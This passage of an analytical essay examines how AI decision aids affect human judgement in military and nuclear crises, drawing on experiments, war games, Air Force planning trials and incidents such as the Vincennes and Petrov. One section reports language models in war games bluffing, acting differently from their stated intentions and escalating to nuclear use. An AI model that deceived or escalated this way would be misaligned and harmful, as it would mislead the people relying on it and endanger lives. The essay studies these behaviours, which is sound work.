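A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose a satellite report is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. Its weight is then 3, using base-10 logarithms. This weight does not account for how likely an attack was before the report. If the odds of an attack were 1 to 100,000 beforehand, the report raises them to 1 to 100, so a false alarm is still by far the more likely explanation. Le and colleagues note that adding up the weights identifies the most likely hypothesis only if all the hypotheses were equally likely to begin with.

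Their method also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. In the same example, suppose the writers of an intelligence summary warn of an attack because they have read the satellite report. If the software gives the summary its own weight of 3, the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of an attack, although nobody has learned anything new. A list of pros and cons for a president would need to show which entries come from the same source.

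Le and colleagues tested the idea on house prices. They showed 302 online participants six features of each of 12 houses and asked whether the price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

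| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence on all three prices | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The error score also accounts for people's confidence. Showing evidence on all three prices cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised disagreement with right ones by about seven. All three groups took around 18 minutes. People shown this evidence still agreed with 53% of wrong predictions. They would probably have made some of these mistakes without AI, but the experiment had no group without AI for comparison.

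This AI was unusually poor, as it was wrong about half the houses. If people behaved the same way with a better aid, the recommendation would lead to fewer mistakes overall unless the aid was wrong more than about 24% of the time. Even that threshold assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price. Tests on routine cases alone would therefore probably favour the recommendation.

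Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one, and every participant wrongly chose medium. People did notice when the evidence was evenly balanced. In a follow-up with 95 people, several said that two prices looked equally plausible and that they had gone back to the features of the house to decide.

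### The amount of evidence people want

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for an effect that accuracy scores can miss. Their 290 online participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, in puzzles full of misleading links. GPT-4's answers, where people saw them, were right 70% of the time. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell real themes from false ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before saying yes (the criterion). If *H* is the share of real themes that a person accepts and *F* the share of false ones, then:

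sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A criterion of 0 means the person leans towards neither yes nor no, and a higher criterion means they demand more evidence.

| Design | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
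| Recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Exploring evidence with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people with a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence. If people had a sensitivity of 1 and the study's baseline criterion of 1.16, for example, they would accept about 5% of false themes and 25% of real ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise those shares to about 9% and 37%.

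The tool for exploring other interpretations is the closest test here of listing pros and cons for every option while still recommending one. People who used it had about the same criterion as people given a plain recommendation, and still wanted less evidence before saying yes. Adding the case for waiting to a screen that recommends a strike may therefore not undo the recommendation's effect.

Whether a lower criterion is worse depends on the task. People without AI were very cautious in this one, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. A hospital that wanted to miss fewer tumours might welcome that shift, but an officer deciding whether a missile attack is real should want to avoid it. The advantage of leaving out the recommendation is uncertain, because the −0.09 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.21 to 0.03, a range that includes the estimate for a plain recommendation.

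When Benk and Miller say experts were just as susceptible as novices, they are comparing lay people who knew more about this kind of puzzle with lay people who knew less. The experiment does not show how a radar officer with 20 years' experience would respond.

Exploring the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for a recommendation alone. This result may differ from the house-price experiment because of the display. Le and colleagues used six short features and three possible answers, while Benk and Miller's participants had to work through the interpretations themselves. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) accepts that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and recommends it for important decisions when people have time to explore their options.

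### What the list includes

A list of options can influence a choice even without a recommendation or argument. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and four colleagues showed this in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), with 2,957 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary war that began when Iran attacked the United States. The US was expected to win on the ground but, in most versions, to lose between 100 and 40,000 more troops. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. Half of the participants chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. For the other half, the strike would kill two million. Later, everyone chose again from all three options.

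| Strike on the first list | Chose a strike from the first list | Chose the smaller strike from the full list | Chose the larger strike from the full list | Chose either strike from the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Adding the smaller strike raised support for using nuclear weapons from 27.6% to 40%. The people who changed their minds included 169 who had first preferred the ground war. One participant described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain".

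The rise alone doesn't prove a bias, because a person can reasonably reject a strike that would kill two million people and accept one that would kill 100,000. The last column of the table is better evidence. By then everyone was choosing from the same three options, but 40% of those who had first considered the larger strike chose a nuclear attack, compared with 32.2% of those who had first considered the smaller one. With more than 1,200 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A briefer who opened with the largest strike could make a smaller one look moderate.

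Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, which described the study before publication, called this a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. In the published results, however, adding the larger strike to the list hardly changed overall support for a nuclear attack. Of the people who had chosen the smaller strike, 11.6% switched to the larger one and 9.3% went back to the ground war.

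The results also present planners with an awkward trade-off, because adding the smaller strike made nuclear use more likely but could reduce deaths. If the president chose as a randomly picked participant did in the group that first saw the larger strike, the expected number of Iranian deaths from a nuclear attack would be 552,000 (27.6% of two million) with only that strike on the list, and about 137,000 with both available. Limited options might therefore save lives in a war like this one. The calculation leaves out any retaliation, however, and against a country with nuclear weapons, a higher chance of a first strike could lead to far more deaths than the smaller strike prevented.

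In another experiment, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, Slovic and three others tested whether people choose differently when a list of options says that they may decline to launch. According to Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people chose "no launch" when they saw it, but most chose some form of retaliation when it was missing. Weiner told Scientific American that the people who switched to "no launch" would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Neither account gives percentages, and the study was still a manuscript when Slovic and colleagues listed it, so the size of the effect is unclear.

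Weiner thinks that people under pressure fail to come up with options that nobody has offered them. Survey participants may also assume that they have to pick one of the printed answers. A president does not have to, but might take the absence of a waiting option to mean that the advisers have ruled out waiting. No missiles leave unless the president orders it, so not launching is the default, but a page that shows only strikes can make not launching look like a failure to decide.

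Weiner wants every briefing to present the option of not launching with the same visual and spoken emphasis as the strikes. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* also proposes adding "pause and verify" and non-nuclear responses to the list of options. These additions would steer the president too, since no list is neutral, but there is a good case for them. A president who declines to launch at minute 17 can still order a strike later from the submarines, but cannot recall missiles that have left their silos.

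The order of information also matters in everyday decisions. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues' *First Impressions* (2026), 278 people judged four products on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. They read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could change an opinion formed from the summary. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

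This is mildly encouraging for a president who hears a machine-made summary before the reports behind it, because the reports could still change his or her mind. But the reviews were short and easy to understand, whereas most presidents would need an officer to explain raw radar data.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Le and colleagues list four versions from earlier research. People may have to ask for the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or work from the AI's explanation without seeing its recommendation.

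Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three in *To Trust or to Think*. Over-reliance was lower than with ordinary recommendations and explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. If a hospital let its doctors choose their own software, they might reject the safest version.

Cognitive forcing can also make people reject good advice. The house-price experiment used a form of it, showing people evidence without the prediction it referred to. This reduced agreement with wrong predictions but more than doubled disagreement with right ones, and the error score did not improve. People struggled to interpret the evidence without knowing which price it supported, so many ignored it and judged the house for themselves.

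Asking people to answer first has had better results. In the alien-medicine puzzles, it reduced over-reliance under time pressure. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made predictions about diabetes more accurate. However, Swaroop and colleagues warned that experts who answer first may also disregard good advice.

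In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and overriding it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. It would have been three times as likely if people had overridden right and wrong advice at the same rate, so they had some ability to spot bad advice. Even so, a design that simply made them override the AI more often would have added mistakes.

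Results from other studies are similarly mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The interventions, including explanations and changes to the order of events, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices.

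### Fitting the designs into seven minutes

Planners could add "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to the option book months ahead, and decide then whether to list the largest strike first, so these changes would take no time in a crisis. They could also write the pros and cons in advance, but the president would still have to read them. If each of four options had three points for and three against, at 15 words a point, the list would come to 360 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take one and a half of the seven minutes, before any discussion.

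Forcing the president to answer before hearing any advice would be a poor use of the time, because he or she would know almost nothing about the attack when the call began. It would be better to require the head of Strategic Command to write down a recommendation before opening the software's, while others were still getting the president on the line. The president would lose no time and could then compare two judgements formed separately. A compulsory 30-second wait would take up about 7% of the president's seven minutes, and there is little evidence that it would improve the decision unless someone used the pause to check the radars.

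Listing the evidence for and against each hypothesis suits the question of whether an attack is real, because there are two main possibilities, attack and false alarm, and only a few independent sources. A display could show what each source would report in either case and what it has reported so far, with a blank for radars that cannot yet detect the missiles. Officers could confirm each entry by telephone. Such a list is less suited to choosing a response, because nobody can check most arguments about what an enemy will do next within minutes. A leader with two days to decide how to answer a nuclear strike in a regional war would have time to question those arguments and to ask which options the software had left out.

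## Surveys, war games and planning trials

Tasks about house prices and alien medicines are very different from responding to a missile attack. Some researchers have come closer to decisions of state by giving people military tasks, asking them to act as president, or watching professional planners work with new software, but they give up some control in return. A survey can randomly assign thousands of people to different kinds of advice, but it can't make them feel that anything is at stake. A simulator or war game can put people under pressure, but it usually has too few players to isolate the effect of the advice. In a trial run by an armed force, real planners use real products, but the force decides what to measure and publish.

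### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz's view that people who know a little about AI trust it too much is based on a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed participants pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

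Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI, and whether they had used it or written programs. The table gives the estimated chance that someone would change their answer after advice from an AI.

| Part of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
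| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall in reliance at the top end is less certain than it looks in the table. The published coefficients for the combined score give 16% only for a perfect score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.86, where they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, while three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The raw averages do peak earlier, near 0.22, and then decline. But only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the evidence that expertise reduces reliance is weaker than the evidence that a little familiarity goes with more reliance.

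The curve also counts changes towards both right and wrong advice, so it measures reliance rather than over-reliance. Most participants had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice, when guessing would have given them 2.5. The results for people who did badly in practice are a better sign that a background in AI helps. Among those with little background, about half of the changes they made on an AI's advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. This doesn't show that a course on AI would improve anyone's judgement, because people who already know a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways.

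Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who were training to be US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the public followed it an estimated 18.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 21.3%) and the cadets 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%).

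This comparison probably understates the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer was already wrong, and the public probably gave more wrong first answers, since they got 52% right during practice and the cadets got 77%.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that it was their training in AI and in high-stakes decisions, but accept that they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took part in 2025, whereas the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The estimates adjust for practice scores and background in AI, but they can't separate the effect of the year from differences between the groups.

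The cadets paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded confidence. It would be if the label reflected good testing, but in this experiment the researchers chose the label independently of whether the advice was correct.

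Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45% and 44% of the rounds they counted. But the count appears to include rounds in which people had already given the AI's answer, and to treat them as having rejected advice they agreed with. The public's total is 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (702 people × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). It is therefore unclear whether the cadets relied too little on the AI, or whether whatever protected them from bad advice also made them more likely to accept good advice.

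### Figures in a briefing

Surveys about nuclear strikes mostly involve no AI, but they can show how the contents of a briefing affect a choice. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, which used an imaginary war with Iran, support for a nuclear strike rose with the number of American troops it would save. Participants who read about political tension and public opposition at home instead of troop deaths supported a strike less than those who read that 100 troops would die.

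Support for a strike depended on the initial number of expected troop deaths as well as the number of lives saved. A strike that reduced expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 won less support than one that reduced them from 8,000 to zero, although each would save 8,000 lives. An information synthesis could therefore sway a president if it included expected casualties for one response but not another, or if it highlighted that a strike would reduce losses to zero.

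The researchers also asked about eight personal attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer, and each one predicted support for using nuclear weapons. An aid that worked well with a cross-section of officers might therefore affect a president with unusually punitive views differently. Testers could at least check whether people with such views use the advice differently.

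Surveys like this are much better for comparing the effects of different briefings than for predicting how many leaders would launch. The scenario comes from a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which, according to Scientific American, around 56% of participants would approve a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians. Fewer than a third preferred such a strike in the newer experiment, which included versions with far fewer troops at risk. That difference probably explains some of the gap, but either figure could be cited as the level of "support for nuclear use".

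### Eight minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, who worked on the "no launch" experiment, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at a peace institute in Hamburg, tried to recreate the pressure that a survey leaves out. Their virtual-reality simulation is called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's card of authentication codes. Participants are sworn in as president, then learn that missiles are on their way. They have a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles destroy the American silos.

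In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes a simulation in which he had to choose among options on three sheets of paper while people shouted at him through an earpiece and from screens. The most moderate option would have killed at least five million people and the most extensive up to 45 million. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped design the simulation, Weiner and Kütt collected their data in late 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington.

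Most participants launched a counter-strike, but accounts differ on how many. One account gives 90% of 79 participants, or about 71 people. Notes to Riles's later interview with Weiner, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, give two-thirds, which would be about 53 of the 79. Rounding cannot explain the gap. The figures may cover different groups, since the project consisted of one experiment and two sets of controlled observations, or they may count different choices as a counter-strike. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can recount.

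Riles also reports that many participants launched despite warnings that the information was uncertain and the alarm might be false. Under pressure, they relied on language and habits they had learned from institutions, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives. In a 2024 talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner presented the results as a reason to doubt that any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision-making during an attack.

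The simulation tests the existing procedure, with human advisers, printed options and no AI adviser, so it can't show whether software would make a president more or less likely to launch. All the printed options Borger describes were strikes, so the list may account for some of the launches, as it did in Weiner's survey.

The results suggest that people working without software could make far more errors in a crisis than the 10% assumed in the earlier invented example. If the alarm in the simulation were false, at least two-thirds of the participants would have started a nuclear war. Even an unreliable aid might prevent some of those launches.

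Weiner and Kütt's simulation would be a good place to test this. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a machine-made summary or recommendation. However, if 90% launch without an aid, a harmful aid could raise that figure by at most ten percentage points, and a study with 79 people would probably miss a change of that size. Researchers would therefore need a version with more ambiguous evidence, in which roughly half of unaided participants chose to wait.

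### Human players

War games add an enemy who can respond, whereas a participant in virtual reality faces one whose missiles are already in the air. Players take the parts of leaders or advisers, and what one side does changes the situation for the other. That makes war games useful for studying escalation, in which each side's response makes the conflict more intense. But a game needs many people for several hours, and two groups that start from the same crisis may soon face quite different ones. If only the group with an AI adviser goes to war, the cause could be the adviser or one stubborn player.

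Repeating a simpler game many times can help. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum built an experimental war game called SIGNAL to study whether tailored nuclear weapons make countries more likely to cross the nuclear threshold, and compared the results with those of a survey experiment. The same combination would suit research on decision aids. The survey could measure how a recommendation affects a single choice, and the game could show whether the effect grows or disappears once an opponent reacts.

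Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, worked with Max Lamparth and others to put national security experts and language models through the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected what they chose. The study dates from 2024, so the gap may be quite different with current models. Sensitivity to framing would be awkward in an adviser, because two officers who described the same crisis in different words could get different advice.

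### Language models as leaders

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. All three companies have since released more capable models.

On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only that model.

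The models often bluffed. They also treated nuclear weapons as usable, and Payne found no sign of a taboo holding them back, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to make concessions or withdraw, even when losing.

Results changed greatly when a scenario had a deadline. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of the six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with a deadline. Payne describes one model as seemingly passive when a crisis had no time limit, but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The number of games was small, and the scenarios differed in other ways, but the results suggest that testing a model only in open-ended scenarios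 may not be enough to approve it for crisis use.

A deadline in these games set the turn by which a side had to win. It didn't shorten the time a model had to think, so it differs from the time pressure in the human experiments. The models probably became more aggressive because they could now lose by waiting. A human leader could reason the same way, so the change isn't necessarily a fault specific to AI.

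A model's moves as a player are only indirect evidence of what it would advise a president to do. Each model played the leader of one side, and every game ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout. The same model might give much more cautious answers if a president's staff asked it for every reasonable option, or for the strongest case for waiting. The opponent was also a model, so some of the escalation may have come from the pairing. Advice also has to persuade someone before it takes effect, unlike a player's move.

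Some of Payne's findings could nevertheless apply to models used as advisers. A model playing a leader has to judge what the enemy intends, as an adviser would. One model in the games reasoned that its rival might take a signal for weakness, "which we can exploit". An adviser could include the same argument in a list of pros and cons, and a model that never chose concessions as a player might leave them off a list of options. Payne also noticed that the models' styles resembled those of earlier models from the same companies in a different game, so a newer version won't necessarily behave differently.

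The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could give officers the same crisis, provide half of them with advice from a model, and compare the orders the two groups give. Repeating it with several models and several wordings of the request would show which differences between the models still affect the orders when a person makes the decision.

### Plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested its own planners against software that writes courses of action, in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, DASH-2, was a two-week event in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available.

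In DASH-2, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to a general's briefing reported by Breaking Defense (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast per plan. But The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes the general as conceding that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

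The official account, Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It describes the software as about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. One algorithm gave valid recommendations 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible, because human planners also produce plans that don't work.

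Nellis Air Force Base reports that the software in DASH-3 took account of risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, and produced its plans in under a minute. With the best tools, 97% of the plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning plausible but invented output.

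| Trial | Planner | Time | Plans judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | People | about 16 minutes for three plans | similar to the software |
| DASH-2 | Software | about 8 seconds for ten plans | 70% for one algorithm |
| DASH-3 | People | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| DASH-3 | Software | under a minute | 97% for the best tools |

The comparison is between the best of several tools, at 97%, and human planners in general, at 48%. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the scenario combined several services and kinds of warfare in a way that Air Force training doesn't typically cover. Some planners were probably working outside their specialty, which may have made the task unusually hard for them. Software also has an advantage if its vendor can put the data into a suitable form before the timed task begins.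 In a real war, a unit might have to do that work itself, from late or contradictory reports.

The result still matters despite these reservations. Suppose a commander approves every plan from the best software, and 3% of them are unworkable. To do as well with the human plans, the commander would have to catch about 97% of the unworkable ones while approving all the good ones, and few people are that good at checking. For a task like the one in DASH-3, a commander who trusted the software completely would probably approve fewer unworkable plans than one who carefully reviewed the human teams' plans.

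The criteria that the Air Force lists for a viable plan concern whether a force could carry it out, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel and arrive on time. They don't cover whether the strike is worth making or how an enemy would respond. A plan to hit a missile base could meet every criterion and still start a nuclear war. For nuclear strikes, software of this kind would be more useful to the planners who match weapons to targets months in advance than to a president deciding whether to launch.

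The number of plans also creates work. In DASH-2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could read them all, so a staff officer or the software would have to pick a few. If checking one plan took two minutes, checking even ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write three.

The published results from DASH-2 and DASH-3 cover speed, quantity and viability, but not how often commanders spotted an unworkable plan or whether they became less careful after a long run of good ones. These measurements matter most for over-reliance, and the experiments on simulated life-support systems and aircraft icing suggest that the results could be poor. With the best DASH-3 tools, a commander would see an average of 32 workable plans for each unworkable one, and so would get very little practice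 in finding mistakes.

The Air Force could measure this in a later trial without much extra effort. Organisers could slip a few plans with known faults, some obvious and some subtle, into the software's output and record which ones commanders approved when given two minutes to decide and when given twenty. They would also need to present the same faulty plans as the work of human staff, since commanders may miss the faults just as often then.

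## Accidents, near misses and use in war

Accident investigators often reconstruct what was on the screen and who said what, so their inquiries provide evidence about decisions made when lives were at stake. In four well-documented incidents between 1979 and 2003, people had only minutes to judge what a computer was showing them. More recent cases from Iran and Gaza involve AI, but the public evidence about them is much weaker.

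### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's formal investigation, could compare recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

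The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The Aegis recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending and speeding up, and that it was sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. An operator had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

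The crew had other information too, much of it misleading. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Someone looked for it in the timetable of civilian flights but missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate *Sides*, had been following the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

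Aegis provided information synthesis, the third of the six steps. It combined radar and transponder data into a picture but did not propose firing. Fogarty concluded that it had worked as designed, and that stress and a fixation on the expected attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw. O'Connor (2026) likewise recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed people, at a time when there was almost no AI.

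The case therefore supports building better aids. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to read its altitude on a smaller display and compare it with an earlier figure. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the Navy to consider adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The software had also changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to another aircraft. Some later analysts think the captain asked about the old number and was told the other aircraft's altitude.

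The Navy later funded TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress. One of its prototype displays listed the evidence that an aircraft was hostile, the evidence against and the evidence still missing, much as Miller's evaluative AI would decades later. Such a display would have shown the airliner's climb and civilian code alongside its silence on the radio.

A recommendation might also have helped, depending on where its data came from. Software that used only the recorded flight path and transponder code would probably have advised holding fire, but if it had accepted the crew's mistaken F-14 identification, it could have advised shooting.

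### Patriot batteries in Iraq

On 23 March 2003, in the first week of the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to respond. They checked for a friendly transponder signal, received none and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

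The crew had little other information. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through another unit. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on weapons from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq had. It also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A pause would have been a useful check here because it would have provided new data.

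For a crew with orders to defend itself against such missiles, the classification was close to the sixth step, a recommendation to fire. In a second shooting, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how the software displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired, which goes beyond all six steps.

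The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that operators had learned to trust the software in a system designed to defend against heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles. The Patriots engaged nine, eight with confirmed success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Even if the software had mistaken only one mission in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

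John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, blamed training as well as trust in the system, because crews had practised drills more than judgement. But slower and more sceptical crews might have let some of the nine missiles through. Tighter criteria and working communications would have reduced the danger to friendly aircraft without that risk.

### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

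On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Duty officers contacted the sites that received the satellite and radar data, learned that they had detected nothing, and concluded after about six minutes that the attack was not real. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

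The screens provided an information synthesis, and the officers recognised the error because they could get the underlying reports another way. Any reasonably careful officer with a telephone could have done the same without unusual insight into Soviet intentions, so this case is a better model for a procedure than the more famous Soviet one.

That case took place on 26 September 1983, at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow. The system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had a few minutes to report to his superiors, and told them it was a false alarm. He had no confirmation until later, when ground radars detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

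According to David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for *The Dead Hand* (2009), Petrov expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and staff who watched the missile fields through an optical channel could not see a launch. These were good reasons for doubt, but they didn't settle the matter, and Petrov later put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Another officer who saw the same screen might have passed the warning on.

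Petrov spared Soviet leaders a false report at a tense time, but nobody knows what they would have done with it. Much of the story depends on his own recollections, given years later. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have decided to use nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system.

Like the display on the *Vincennes*, this screen was an information synthesis. In both false alarms, people knew something that the display left out. On the *Vincennes*, the system held the crucial facts, but the crew replaced them with what they expected to see. Petrov also relied on an expectation, but his happened to be right. Telling officers to trust their judgement over the screen would have helped in Petrov's position but would not have saved the airliner, whereas telling them to consult a separate source would have been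 sound advice for both Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew.

### Why these cases are famous

The four incidents can also be sorted by whether the software was right and what people did with its output.

| Software's output | People acted on it | People rejected or misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Largely right | Routine work | *Vincennes* |
| Wrong | Patriot shootings | 1979 false alarm, Petrov |

Historians rarely write about the top left cell, although it probably contains most of the decisions. They also overlook many undramatic errors. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that, over 18 months, the US warning system had produced about 150 false alarms that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks. Only four, including the one in November 1979, went to a higher-level conference, and few people have heard of the others.

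Nobody can estimate from these cases how often people are right to override a machine. Critics of automation tend to cite Petrov and its supporters can cite the *Vincennes*, but each example is compatible with almost any underlying rate. The nuclear cases are also biased, because if somebody had acted on a false alarm and started a full-scale war, there might be no inquiry to read. The absence of such a disaster in the record is therefore only limited evidence that the procedures were safe.

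### Maven and Agent Network

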